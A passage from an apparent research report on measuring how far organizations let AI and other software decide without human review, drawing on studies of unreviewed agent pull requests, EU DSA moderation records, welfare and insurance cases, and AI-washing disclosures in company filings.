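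AIDev's timing also matters because its data come from near the beginning of the period Agarwal and colleagues studied, when unreviewed merging was most common. In those early months of coding agents, OpenAI's Codex had been out for less than two months but had already opened over 400,000 pull requests.

Counting projects also gives different results from counting requests. If one project merges 90 requests without review and nine others each review and merge one, about 91 percent of requests go unreviewed, but only 10 percent of projects skip review. The share of projects that review nothing can also fall just because agents submit more requests. A project that randomly skips review half the time has a 50 percent chance of reviewing nothing in a month with one agent request, but about a 6 percent chance in a month with four. This effect can't explain the whole decline that Agarwal and colleagues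 found, because the share of individual requests merged without review also fell. Some of the decline could come from projects that are more cautious starting to use agents later.

The figures also suggest that projects decide what to review partly by risk. Agent requests that only added or changed tests went unreviewed 69 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for bug fixes. For human requests, the rate ranged from 8 to 14 percent across different kinds of change.

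### Who counts as a reviewer

When measuring the decline from 34 to 13 percent, Agarwal and colleagues counted a request as reviewed even if the only person who commented on it was its author. For an agent's request, the author is usually the person who told the agent to write it. The table gives averages across projects over the whole period, broken down by who discussed the merged request.

| People who took part | Agent requests | Human requests |
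|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

If the person who ran the agent counts as the author, an independent reviewer looked at 25.4 percent of agent requests and 48 percent of human ones. If the agent counts as the author, the person who ran it is an independent reviewer, and the figure for agent requests rises to 65.5 percent. Agarwal and colleagues point out that researchers could defend either choice, and that the two choices lead to opposite conclusions about whether oversight is weaker for AI-written code.

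For a test of delegation, it makes more sense to treat the person as a reviewer of the agent's work, because they can still stop or change it. But their review is less independent than one between two programmers, where the reader doesn't share the writer's assumptions.

The same ambiguity probably explains a strange result in *On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026), which compared requests in the same projects over the same period and looked for feedback from anyone except the request's creator and AI bots. Among merged requests that people had submitted with an agent's help, 79 percent had no such feedback, compared with 19.8 percent of those by people working without one. When the agent submitted the request from its own account, fewer than 2 percent of merged requests lacked human feedback. In those cases, the record probably treats the agent as the creator, so feedback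 from the person who ran it counts as someone else's. That is more likely than projects scrutinizing one group so closely and ignoring the other.

*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) contains a similar case. In projects that had previously merged over 91 percent of their agent requests, 97 percent of the merged Codex fixes for slow software had no third-party review. Codex usually works through its user's account, so a fix counts as having no third-party review even if that user read the code before merging it.

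Estimates vary widely even within the AIDev dataset. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) looked for any comment by a person on agent requests that had been merged or rejected in projects with at least 500 stars, and found none on 11 percent of the 11,048 requests. Duma and colleagues counted reviews instead, and found that about 84 percent of agent requests had no human reviewer. A competitive delegation model calibrated to "the share of AI work that nobody reviews" would give very different results depending on which figure the modeler used.

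### The same reviewers, more code

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, studied 2,135 open-source projects from AI companies and other organizations that do prominent AI work. They counted a merged request as reviewed if someone other than its author had given it a formal review within eight weeks. This doesn't measure how thorough the review was, so reviews could become less thorough while the rate stays steady. For requests with no sign of AI use, the rate was about 78 percent in early 2024 and 79 percent in June 2026. For requests with traces of AI use, it was 71 percent in June 2026, but that gap disappears when projects are weighted by their number of regular contributors instead of requests.

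Bodkin and colleagues identified 42 high-volume accounts, each of which had merged at least 300 requests in a single quarter. People reviewed about 48 percent of these accounts' requests in March 2024 and 20 percent in June 2026, though the decline was smaller in projects that were active throughout. The researchers selected the accounts by volume alone, so it is unclear how much of this work AI wrote.

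Across all three groups, the review rate fell from about 77 to 68 percent between those two months, even though the rate for ordinary requests barely changed. About half of the fall came from less review of the high-volume accounts' work, and most of the rest came from those accounts making a larger share of all requests. The insurer's growing windshield business had the same effect on its overall rate.

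Reviewers also commented less. By June 2026, comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 46 percent of their early-2024 level on requests without detected AI use, and to 36 percent on requests with it. Bodkin and colleagues think this suggests that reviewers were paying less attention. Such a decline would help their case for a new kind of audit, in which staff at AI companies would have to show that they understand the code AI writes for them.

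The paper's own data allow a milder reading. On requests without detected AI use, comments per thousand lines fell by 46 percent between January 2024 and January 2026. But the average reviewed request grew from about 350 lines to 550, while comments per request fell only from about 1.4 to 1.2, so most of the drop came from larger requests. Whether this means worse oversight depends on what the extra lines are, and the line counts include automatically generated files that people wouldn't normally read.

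### When only software does the reviewing

Software can also review code written by AI agents. In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026) compared agents' pull requests in AIDev that had received comments but no formal decision from a reviewer. Projects merged 45.2 percent of the 281 requests reviewed only by software and 68.4 percent of the 1,176 reviewed only by people. They closed 35 percent of the software-reviewed requests without merging them, compared with 22 percent of the human-reviewed ones.

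Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that software can't effectively replace human reviewers, but this correlation is weak evidence for that. A project maintainer may see at a glance that a request is hopeless or unwanted and never comment on it. The request then gets only automated reviews because it was going to fail anyway. They also found that in 60 percent of the rejected software-only requests, less than a third of the automated comments raised a substantive problem. They didn't measure this for merged requests, so the figure doesn't show that poor comments caused the rejections.

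A lower merge rate doesn't necessarily mean worse review, because automated reviewers may be finding real faults that justify more rejections. A better comparison would randomly assign similar pull requests to human or automated review and count the bugs that turned up later.

Some review is also disappearing from the record. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) describes developers who read and correct changes in their conversation with the agent, which leaves no trace in a pull request. Zed, which makes a code editor, turned off pull requests for one of its tools, and by mid-September 2026, 33 people had made 570 changes to it without them. Future studies of GitHub would miss both the changes and any review they got.

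### Trust, convenience, defaults or rivals?

None of these datasets records who competes with whom, so none can show that an organization stopped reviewing AI work because its rivals had. But the evidence from software still makes some versions of the competitive explanation more plausible than others.

Human review of agents' work became more common as agents spread among the projects that Agarwal and colleagues studied. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that review, once dropped, stays dropped. In the four-parameter model, a project that merges agents' work unchecked and later starts reviewing it adds to r, the rate of reversal. However, most open-source projects give their software away, so they have little market share to lose by being slow. Agarwal and colleagues also cite a study by Yu and colleagues, which found that individual reviewers approved more and commented less over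 time.

Some projects have also adopted their own oversight rules. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, describe a survey by Hora and Robbes of the 1,000 GitHub projects with the most stars. Of these, 118 had a policy on AI, and 74 percent of those policies required human involvement, so fewer than one in ten of the projects surveyed had such a requirement.

Companies face more competitive pressure than volunteers do. Faros AI, which sells tools for tracking developers' work, compared each client organization's periods of lowest and highest AI use. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* reports that the median time pull requests spent in review was more than five times as long when AI use was highest, and merges without any review were up 31.3 percent. This fits Kulveit and colleagues' argument that human oversight is too slow for AI. But the increase in unreviewed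 merges may not be due to competition, since a monopolist would also be tempted to skip some reviews if its programmers were waiting days for them.

Competition is probably fiercest among the companies developing AI. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, as saying he barely looks at raw code anymore. They note that no leading AI company publishes measures of how well its staff understand the code that agents write. The steady review rates in AI companies' open-source projects are mildly reassuring, but those companies may handle their private code differently.

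Anthropic's change of default could easily mislead researchers studying rivalry. Suppose five competing firms all use Claude Code, and human approvals drop at all five in the same week. A researcher who didn't know about the new default might conclude that the firms had copied one another and estimate a large value for b, the parameter for switching driven by rivals. But because the drop came from one supplier changing a setting, it belongs in m, the model's rate of independent switching, which would jump for every customer at once whether or not they had competitors.

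Competition between AI suppliers might still have contributed to the change. OpenAI's Codex also has an automated review mode, and a company whose agent keeps asking for permission could lose customers to one whose agent doesn't. People would then hand over more decisions because AI companies compete, even if the organizations using the AI felt no pressure. This is a guess, since Anthropic gives safety and convenience as its reasons for the change, and Hendrycks and Kulveit and colleagues write mainly about pressure on the organizations that use AI.

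Researchers could at least measure how much the default matters. Auto mode became the default for small teams in August, while large organizations still had to choose it. Both groups had access to the same software, so if human approvals fell sharply among the small teams and hardly changed among the large organizations during those weeks, the default caused most of the drop. Anthropic has the logs to make this comparison.

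## Administrative records of decisions made without human review

GitHub's records of code review are a by-product of programmers' work. In most industries, comparable records exist only where a law requires them. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) has required large online platforms since September 2023, and smaller ones since February 2024, to file a public statement each time they restrict a user's post, product listing or account. Each statement gives the reason for the restriction and whether software made the decision. Platforms now file hundreds of millions of these statements a month, but it is difficult to measure human review from them.

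### Building a time series

The goal is to measure the monthly share of an organization's decisions that took effect before any person had checked them. Suppose the motor insurer settles 100 claims. Staff settle 40 and software settles 60, of which adjusters check 15. The review rate, which covers only the software's decisions, is 25 percent, while 45 percent of all claims took effect without human review. The second figure also rises when software takes over claims that staff used to settle, so it combines delegation with the removal of review. A researcher should report both figures if the records allow it.

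What counts as one decision can be unclear. When a platform closes an account with 1,000 posts, that could count as one decision or as 1,001, one for the account and one for each post. A sensible approach is to count each action that the affected person could contest on its own, and to keep this rule fixed over time.

Any measure of the share of decisions made without human review should count all decisions, including those in the customer's favor. The EU's Digital Services Act database contains only restrictions, so it omits automated decisions to leave a post online. Researchers can use it to calculate what share of restrictions platforms automate, but not what share of all moderation decisions.

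*Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, guidance from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), requires a person's involvement to be active and not merely symbolic. It cites European guidelines under which a decision isn't "based solely" on automated processing if a person reviews the software's recommendation and takes other factors into account. Most administrative records can't show whether an approval met that test.

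### When easy cases multiply

A made-up shopping website removes spam listings and closes the accounts of suspected fraudsters. In both years below, 90 percent of the removals and 10 percent of the closures get no human review.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Listings removed | 1,000 | 7,000 |
| Removed without human review | 900 | 6,300 |
| Accounts closed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Closed without human review | 100 | 100 |
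| Share of all decisions without human review | 50% | 80% |

The total share rises by 30 percentage points only because there is more spam. The staff review 1,600 decisions, up from 1,000.

To separate the two causes, let s be the share of all decisions that belong to a given kind and u the fraction of that kind that nobody reviews. The total share without review is U = Σsu, summed over the kinds of decision. Its change between two years is

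ΔU = Σū Δs + Σs̄ Δu

where a bar means the average of the two years. The first sum is the effect of a changing mix and the second is the effect of changing review. On the website, removals grow from 50 to 87.5 percent of decisions. The first sum is therefore 0.9 × 0.375 − 0.1 × 0.375, or 0.30, and the second is zero.

In the total, a deleted spam listing also counts the same as a closed account. If a closure matters 100 times as much to the people affected, the weighted share of decisions made without review is about 11 percent in the first year and 15 percent in the second. Decisions on loans or insurance claims can naturally be weighted by the money at stake, but any weight for social media posts is a judgment, so researchers should choose it before they see the results.

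### What the DSA database shows

On September 2, 2026, the front page of the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* showed 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms over the previous 180 days, with 43 percent of the decisions fully automated. Ten days earlier, the Commission had put the automated share at 42 percent. The two periods share 170 of their 180 days, so the difference is weak evidence of a trend.

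A longer series is possible. Statements disappear from the website's search after 180 days, but according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* they remain in the daily files that anyone can download. The Commission also publishes monthly summaries that count statements for each combination of platform, day, type of violation and degree of automation. Maynard, in *From Aggregate Reports to Individual Decisions*, describes using these summaries to build a table that starts in September 2023.

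Maynard warns that almost any total across platforms mainly reflects Google Shopping, which delists enormous numbers of products. *European Commission Publishes Interactive Summary of Platform Content Moderation Data*, an undated summary by the US privacy group EPIC, attributes more than 2.8 billion of nearly 3.5 billion statements to Google Shopping. If Google Shopping still filed 80 percent of statements in September 2026, a 10-point change in its automated share would move the overall automated share by 8 points. TikTok filed 169 million statements in the second half of 2025, so the same change at TikTok would barely change the overall share.

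Two audits of social media platforms give more useful figures. *The DSA Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2023) covers all 353 million statements that the eight largest platforms filed in the database's first 100 days. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) covers 630 million statements from the same platforms for the second half of 2025. In the table, "fully automated" means that software both found the content and decided what to do about it.

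| Platform | First 100 days, from September 2023 | Second half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 92% fully automated | 91% fully automated |
| Pinterest | 98% partially automated decisions | 99% partially automated decisions |
| Facebook | 99% partially automated decisions | None fully automated |
| Instagram | 93% partially automated decisions | None fully automated |
| X | No automation | Almost no automation |

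The other three platforms relied more on people in 2023. YouTube fully automated 28 percent of its restrictions, LinkedIn left most decisions to people after software had found the content, and Snapchat used no automation in 74 percent of cases.

The five platforms in the table reported little change in their fully automated shares over two years. Across all eight platforms combined, however, the share fell from about 50 percent to between 24 and 33 percent, depending on how much YouTube automated in 2025. The combined share fell because TikTok filed just over half of all statements in the first period but only 27 percent in the second. A researcher who fitted the four-parameter model to the combined figures might conclude that platforms were restoring human review and estimate a high reversal rate, r, even though TikTok's own fully automated share fell by only one percentage point.

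### What platforms count as automated

The stable figures may also mean only that each platform kept filling in the form the same way. *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (2023) lists three possible values for the field on decisions: not automated, partially automated and fully automated. "Partially automated" could mean that a person approved the software's recommendation for every post, or that a person judged one image and software then removed 10,000 copies without anyone reviewing them.

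Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, classified none of the decisions in these samples as fully automated. But according to its separate transparency reports, which the DSA also requires, Facebook automatically removed 46.7 million pieces of content between April and September 2023, or 94 percent of all its removals. Instagram's share was 98 percent. Meta wrote that its AI typically removes or demotes a post when it is confident enough that the post breaks the rules, and that human reviewers assess the accuracy of its automated systems. That human assessment may be why Meta chose the middle value. Trujillo and colleagues think at least some of these decisions should count as fully automated.

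They are right if human review means a check before the decision takes effect, because an accuracy test on a sample of posts is not such a check. The choice greatly affects the total. If the percentages in Meta's reports applied to all its statements, the fully automated share for the eight platforms in 2023 would be about 73 percent instead of 50 percent.

X's statements are the least believable. In its own report for late August to October 2023, X attributed 74 percent of its actions on accounts and 36.5 percent of its actions on content to automation, but it marked every statement it submitted to the database as manual. It also claimed to have acted on all the content the day it was posted, which people could hardly have managed. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) found that 99 percent of X's statements from the summer and autumn of 2024 still described purely manual moderation. The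 pattern continued in the second half of 2025.

TikTok's discrepancy went the other way. For content other than advertisements, 95 percent of its removals in the database were automatic, compared with 45 percent in its own report for September 2023. By late 2025 the two sources agreed fairly well on automation at TikTok, so someone who used only the reports could find a dramatic rise that doesn't appear in the database. At Pinterest the two sources had diverged by then. Nearly all its statements in the database described partial automation, while its own report described very high levels of full automation.

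Many decisions are missing from the database. YouTube reported taking about 30 million actions on its own initiative in the second half of 2025 against user content that broke its terms, but Trujillo and colleagues found only 170,000 matching statements. LinkedIn reported 4 million such actions and filed 150,000 statements. The researchers don't know the cause, which could be anything from technical faults to different ways of counting. A share calculated from so small a part of the record could be far from the true figure.

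A monthly series should use the date of each decision, because platforms can file their statements weeks later. X filed almost nothing in the first 56 days of the second half of 2025, and its median delay between a decision and the statement about it was about a month. TikTok's typical delay was over two weeks. Researchers should therefore wait several months before treating a month as complete. They also need to remove records with impossible dates. On a single day in May 2024, TikTok filed more than 12,000 statements in which the moderation date was earlier than the date the content was posted, about 0.1 percent of the day's total.

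Separating easy cases from hard ones is difficult because the categories are vague. *When Transparency Falls Short* found that platforms put an average of 41 percent of their statements in late 2024 under "scope of platform service", a label that covers matters as different as nudity and age limits. The categories have since changed to match a new standard form for transparency reports, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under DSA bring enhanced clarity*. This should help future studies but makes comparisons with earlier years harder.

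Academic opinion on the database is divided. *Automated Transparency* (2024), which also covered shopping platforms and app stores, found that reliance on self-reported data limits what outsiders can learn. *Trading nuance for scale?* is more positive and calls the database a useful new tool for researchers and civil society despite its flaws. For measuring human review, the criticism is more convincing. A researcher can give a range for the share of decisions made without human review, counting only fully automated decisions at the low end and adding partially automated ones at the high end. For TikTok, the low end is above 90 percent. For Facebook in 2023, the range runs from zero to at least 99 percent, so almost any change in practice could go undetected.

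### Mortgages, health insurance and welfare debts

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, companies that buy home loans from US lenders, introduced automated underwriting systems in 1995. These systems assess an application and recommend that the lender either approve it or have a person review it more closely. Since 2018, most US lenders have had to report which system they used and what it recommended, but the government leaves the recommendation out of the public files.

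These data can show how automated underwriting spread across lenders and regions, but not whether an underwriter examined the file afterwards. An approval recommendation may lead straight to a loan at one bank and to a two-hour review at another. Competing lenders also use the same systems, so an update by Fannie Mae can change recommendations at hundreds of lenders in the same week. A researcher could mistake this for lenders copying one another, and Anthropic's new default for Claude Code poses a similar problem.

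US health insurers call it auto-adjudication when software settles a claim without human review. For a test of delegation, the share of refusals made this way matters more than the share of all claims. Suppose software pays 80 of every 100 claims automatically and staff review the other 20 before refusing any. Eighty percent of claims get no human review, but a person has looked at every refused claim. If the insurer then lets software refuse 5 of those 20 without review, the overall figure rises only to 85 percent, although the change is much more serious for patients. Insurers would need to publish separate rates for payments and refusals, ideally weighted by the amount claimed.

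In a welfare scheme that became known as Robodebt, the Australian government removed human checks and later had to reverse course. The government compared the income welfare recipients had reported with their tax records, and staff had previously investigated mismatches before claiming a debt. From 2016, software spread a person's annual income evenly over the year and generated a debt if the person couldn't show that the result was wrong. This method was simple arithmetic rather than AI, and it was unreliable for people with irregular work. In November 2019, during a court challenge, the government stopped raising debts based on averaged income alone, and it later repaid many of the people affected.

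The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows the risk of relying on the review rate alone. Software flagged applications as high-risk, and officials then examined them. The authorities wrongly pursued thousands of families for repayments, even though records would have shown human involvement.

### Registers of algorithms

Several governments publish registers of the algorithms they use. These registers could show where agencies have handed decisions to software, but they normally have one entry per system. A chatbot that answers ten questions a day and a program that assesses a million tax returns each get one entry. Counting entries therefore can't show how the share of decisions made without human review changes over time. The number of entries may also grow only because agencies have become better at reporting.

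The Dutch register and the UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard both ask agencies to describe human involvement, and the UK form also asks about the scale of use. The answers mostly describe how a system is supposed to work. "A caseworker makes the final decision" is true whether the caseworker disagrees with the software in one case in five or one in 5,000. The British government gave this kind of answer about software that sorted visa applications by risk, saying that officers still made the decisions. To be useful here, a register would need three numbers for each system every year: how many decisions the system was used in, how many of those a person checked first, and how many that person changed.

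None of these lists is complete. The US federal inventory of AI uses, for example, leaves out national security systems. The lists alone can't reveal how many other systems agencies failed to include, but researchers could estimate the number by comparing the entries with procurement contracts, court cases and freedom-of-information requests.

*Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (2026) evaluates two German registers, MaKI and PLS, against a detailed list of requirements. These include fixed answer options with automatic validation, a connection to the EU's database, and an independent advisory board with members from government, science, civil society and industry. Experience with the DSA database suggests that the board may matter more than the validation. Platforms already have to choose from fixed options there, but Meta and TikTok still give different answers for what looks like similar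 use of software. Someone has to decide what the options mean and check that organizations apply them the same way.

### With and without competitors

The DSA records do little to show whether platforms automated decisions because of competition or to save money. The platforms all compete for users and advertisers, so there is no monopoly to compare them with. The database also started too late to show whether TikTok automated before or after its rivals, because TikTok had already automated more than nine in ten of its restrictions when it began filing.

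Across the eight platforms in 2023, Trujillo and colleagues found a correlation of 0.9 between the number of restrictions per user and how far platforms automated decisions. This suggests that platforms automate to cut costs, since a platform with more to remove saves more by automating, whatever its competitors do. However, the causation could run the other way, because automation makes it cheaper to restrict posts, and eight platforms with unreliable records are weak evidence for either explanation.

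TikTok fully automated about 154 million restrictions in the second half of 2025. It reported that 97.6 percent of the content its software flagged broke the rules. If that figure is correct and applies to all of these restrictions, about 3.7 million were mistakes. If a reviewer cost $20 an hour, spent 30 seconds on each case and caught half of the mistakes, checking everything would cost about $26 million, or $14 for each mistake corrected. A wrongly deleted comment probably costs TikTok much less than that, so the company would have good reason to skip the review even if it had no competitors. A wrongly closed business account might cost it more.

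Robodebt is better evidence that rivalry isn't necessary for an organization to remove human review. A welfare agency can't lose claimants to a faster competitor, yet the Australian government removed human checks under a scheme it expected to save money. Legal action led to the reversal, and restoring the checks didn't put the agency at a competitive disadvantage. A private insurer that restored them might have lost customers to rivals that kept their decisions automated. But a single case can't show whether public agencies generally restore review more readily than companies do. Testing that would require records of many reversals in both sectors, including the dates on which each organization removed and restored human review.

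## Company filings and earnings calls as measures of delegation

Private companies rarely have to publish records of individual decisions. But companies listed on US stock exchanges must describe their business to investors every year in a Form 10-K. Most also hold quarterly earnings calls, in which executives present results and answer analysts' questions. Because these texts come from named firms, researchers can match them to sales and profits, which a test of selection requires. Companies usually discuss whether they use AI, but say much less about who checks it.

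### From a filing to a score

Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, scored the 10-K filings of 510 large US companies from 2016 to 2025. They downloaded the filings from the public database of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets. Because the filings are very long and mention AI only occasionally, the researchers kept only paragraphs containing at least one of about 50 terms, such as "machine learning" or "neural networks". They then gave the paragraphs to GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI language model, with a five-level rubric and told it to reply with a single number. The table paraphrases the rubric and the paper's examples.

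| Score | What the company describes | Example from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No AI use, or AI only as a risk, a future need or something competitors do | Everest: new rules on AI may raise its costs |
| 2 | Exploring AI or preparing to use it | Best Buy: training staff in AI so they can help customers |
| 3 | AI built into particular products or processes | Fiserv: customer service, analytics and fraud mitigation |
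| 4 | AI in production, with explicit financial expectations | FedEx: efficiency gains, and tests of robots that sort packages |
| 5 | AI at the core of strategy and financial results | Meta: ranking posts, targeting advertisements, building new products |

The next step is to compare the model's scores with human judgment. Ideally, two people would score the same sample of paragraphs without seeing each other's answers or the model's. The researchers should then report the percentage of matching scores along with a statistic such as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement that would occur by chance. If 95 of 100 paragraphs deserve a 1, even a model that always answers 1 will agree with the human coders 95 percent of the time.

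Yu and colleagues checked their measure less formally. They refined the rubric and prompt by hand and judged the results largely in line with common expectations, but they report no rate of agreement with independent coders. Checking against expectations tends to favor a measure that reproduces companies' reputations. Apple scored 1 in all ten years, which the researchers consider reasonable because many people think Apple lags behind in AI. Netflix also scored 1 every year, although its software has long recommended films to its customers. Netflix probably doesn't discuss this in its filings in terms that earn a higher score.

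Scores may also depend on which language model produces them. Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026), in *Same Text, Different Numbers*, gave seven models identical instructions for scoring 1,946 earnings calls on 13 measures. The average correlation between two models' rankings of the calls was only 0.52. It was 0.85 for sentiment. Scores can differ even when the rule is precise, since the correlation was 0.23 for a measure that only required counting specific details, such as names and dates, and dividing by the length of the text.

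When Boustanifar and Mansouri averaged the seven models' scores, the rankings were reliable for ten of the 13 measures, but the score levels were reliable for only five. This suggests that the ranking of software companies above utilities in AI use is more trustworthy than the claim that 21 percent of companies have reached level 4, which depends on each model's cutoff between levels 3 and 4. However, Boustanifar and Mansouri didn't test AI adoption, and another model might reproduce Yu and colleagues' scores quite well.

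### From 5 percent to 21 percent

The share of companies at the top two levels, 4 and 5, rose from 5 percent in 2022 to 21 percent in 2025, and reached 62 percent in the technology sector. Technology companies made up two thirds of the companies at level 5 but only about 44 percent of those at levels 4 and 5 combined.

Another 45 percent of companies were at level 3 in 2025. Yu and colleagues label this level "in pilot phase", but the rubric's description covers AI that is already part of a company's products or operations. Counting level 3 as adoption would raise the 2025 figure from 21 to 67 percent. Neither figure is very close to x, the share of output from automating firms, but someone calibrating the four-parameter model to "the share of large firms that use AI" would have to decide which is closer.

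To validate their scores, Yu and colleagues compared industry averages with a US Census Bureau survey that asked businesses whether they used AI to produce goods or services. The correlation was 0.76. In the information sector, for example, about 18 percent of surveyed businesses said yes, and the average score of S&P 500 companies was about 3.3. They also compared the scores with data from Ramp, a corporate card provider, on the share of its clients that pay for AI products. The correlation with Ramp's data rose from 0.72 in 2023 to 0.87 in 2025.

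These comparisons show that the scores put industries in roughly the right order. They are less informative about individual companies, because errors can cancel out in an industry average. Both outside sources also mostly cover much smaller businesses, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. Neither source measures human review, so even a perfect correlation with them wouldn't show that the scores do.

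Some companies' scores change implausibly from year to year. Progressive, a large motor insurer, scored 4 in 2018, 3 in 2019, 1 in 2020 and 3 again in 2021. Tyson Foods fell from 4 in 2023 to 1 in 2024. The companies probably changed the wording of their filings, or the model scored similar wording differently, though they may instead have abandoned AI.

Such errors can seriously distort an estimate of r, the reversal rate. Suppose no automating firm ever goes back, but a random 5 percent of them mistakenly get low scores each year. About 5 percent of automating firms would then appear to reverse every year, and a researcher might set r at 0.05. In the earlier example, an r of that size lowered the long-run share of automation to about 88 percent. Requiring a low score two years in a row would remove most of these false reversals, but it would also delay the detection of real ones by a year.

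### Filings, calls and keyword counts

The simplest text measure is a count of AI mentions. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) found that the share of companies mentioning AI in their 10-K filings rose from 13 percent in 2020 to 51 percent in 2024. But Everest's sentence about the cost of regulation would count as a mention, even though it describes no use of AI. Keyword counts also miss companies that use AI without naming it. For example, if an insurer wrote that it pays most windshield claims "without adjuster involvement", a search for AI terms would miss the sentence.

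Earnings calls date events more precisely than annual filings. If one insurer automated in March and another in October, quarterly calls might show which moved first, but annual filings can't. Analysts can also press executives on subjects that a company left out of its filing. But executives on a call are trying to impress the analysts who rate their shares, and they answer partly without a script. Lawyers usually check a 10-K more carefully, and Yu and colleagues chose these filings partly because the law prohibits materially false statements in them. The difference is one of degree, because the SEC also scrutinizes earnings calls, press releases and investor presentations, as the law firm Gunderson Dettmer notes in *'AI-Washing'*.

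Recent studies of earnings calls try to separate real AI projects from talk. Boustanifar and Mansouri cite a 2026 study by Jia and colleagues, who used ChatGPT-4 to identify discussions of substantive generative AI projects. *Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026) uses a language model to label passages in which a company reports investing in AI, getting good results from it, or having problems with it. The label for problems is particularly useful here because bad experiences may come before a reversal, and Yu and colleagues' rubric has no category for them.

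The same study gives each company the highest value that any of its passages received during the year. This keeps routine talk from obscuring one clear statement about AI, but it also makes companies with more passages look more like adopters. If the model wrongly labels 2 percent of passages as evidence of investment, a company with ten passages has an 18 percent chance of at least one false label, and a company with 40 passages has a 55 percent chance. The study's results were consistent with the share of companies in each industry whose job advertisements mention generative AI.

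### Exaggeration as measurement error

Companies can also mislead a classifier that interprets every statement correctly, by overstating their use of AI to attract investors. Regulators call this AI washing. *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (2026) argues that generative AI has made the problem worse, because a company without AI can now produce a convincing account of its AI almost as easily as a company that has it.

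The effect on an adoption figure depends on two error rates. Let p be the true share of companies that use AI in production, h the fraction of these that the measure correctly identifies, and f the fraction of the others that it wrongly counts. The measured share is then

q = hp + f(1 − p), so p = (q − f)/(h − f)

Suppose h is 80 percent and f is 4 percent. A measured rise from 5 to 21 percent would then mean that the true share rose from about 1 percent to 22 percent. If exaggeration became more common and raised f to 12 percent by 2025, the true share that year would be only 13 percent. These error rates are invented, but with rates like these, a small number of false claims can make up most of a low adoption figure, and growing exaggeration can be mistaken for real adoption.

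Boustanifar and Mansouri cite a proposal by Ludwig and colleagues to correct a language model's output with a small validation sample. Researchers could estimate h and f by having people score a few hundred filings. This would correct the model's misreadings, but false statements in a filing would mislead people too. To measure exaggeration, researchers need information from inside the company or from its customers.

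Velikodny (2026) writes in *Regulating AI Deception in Financial Markets* that competitive pressure has pushed companies to project a technological image. If so, exaggeration grows with rivalry and biases the comparison that a test of competitive delegation needs, whereas random exaggeration would mostly add noise. Suppose one insurer announces AI claims handling and four competitors add a paragraph about AI to their next filings, while all five keep their adjusters. A researcher using text scores would find that the four firms followed their rival and would estimate a high b, the parameter for rival-driven switching, even though competition had changed only what the firms told investors.

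Legal risk can instead lead companies to say less about AI. The American Bar Association's *AI Washing* (2026) reports that AI-related class actions by investors more than doubled from 2023 to 2024. If lawyers respond by toning down what their clients write about AI, adoption scores will fall even if the companies use AI as much as before. Some companies may also say too little. According to Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures*, the SEC's enforcement chief is looking for companies that fail to disclose their use of AI properly.

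The SEC's cases give examples of exaggeration but can't show how common it is. In March 2024, the SEC charged two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, with making false statements about their use of AI (Fortune, 2024). They paid a combined $400,000, according to Gesmer Updegrove's *SEC Warns AI Companies Over Misleading Disclosures* (2026). The Legal 500's *Three New SEC Cases Show Continued Scrutiny Of AI-washing Claims* (2026) reports no SEC actions focused on AI claims in the first half of 2026 and three in August and September. Two of those three concern alleged investment scams and the other concerns a start-up, so they reveal little about the large companies in Yu and colleagues' data.

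### Presto's order takers

Presto Automation, a restaurant technology company then listed on Nasdaq, sold Presto Voice, a system that took orders at drive-through restaurants. In five registration statements between October 2022 and May 2023, the company claimed that the system eliminated human order taking. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), the original version of Presto's own technology needed a person for every order. Software turned the customer's speech into text, and workers in places such as the Philippines and India read the text and entered the order.

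Presto also told investors that it achieved "non-intervention" rates above 95 percent. This figure counted interventions by restaurant staff but not by the workers abroad. In January 2023, one executive complained internally that the AI was doing "NONE of the work". Presto settled the case without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

After learning of the SEC's investigation, Presto disclosed the workers in its October 2023 10-K. In November it added that over 70 percent of orders needed human intervention. In December it explained that that figure applied only to the few restaurants testing a newer version, and that people were involved in every order at most of the others.

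The sequence partly supports Yu and colleagues' reliance on 10-K filings, since the false claims the SEC identified were in other documents and the 10-K contained a correction. But Presto made many of those claims in formal filings, which carry legal liability as 10-Ks do, and it had no established process for checking its filings. False claims can also spread to customers' filings. A restaurant chain that trusted Presto's figures could have told its own investors in good faith that AI was taking its orders.

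The SEC made similar allegations against the founder of Nate, a shopping app. According to the SEC's *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger*, he told investors that AI completed purchases without human involvement, but contract workers entered many of the orders by hand. The law firm Quinn Emanuel writes that he claimed a success rate of 93 to 97 percent, but the government alleges that the actual automation rate was "effectively zero".

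In both cases, the alleged exaggeration was about how much human work had been automated. Companies that sell automation have a reason to hide human workers because software is cheaper to expand. A bank or insurer may instead overstate human review to reassure its customers and regulators. Text measures of human review could therefore be too low for companies that sell automation and too high for banks and insurers.

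### A rubric for delegation and review

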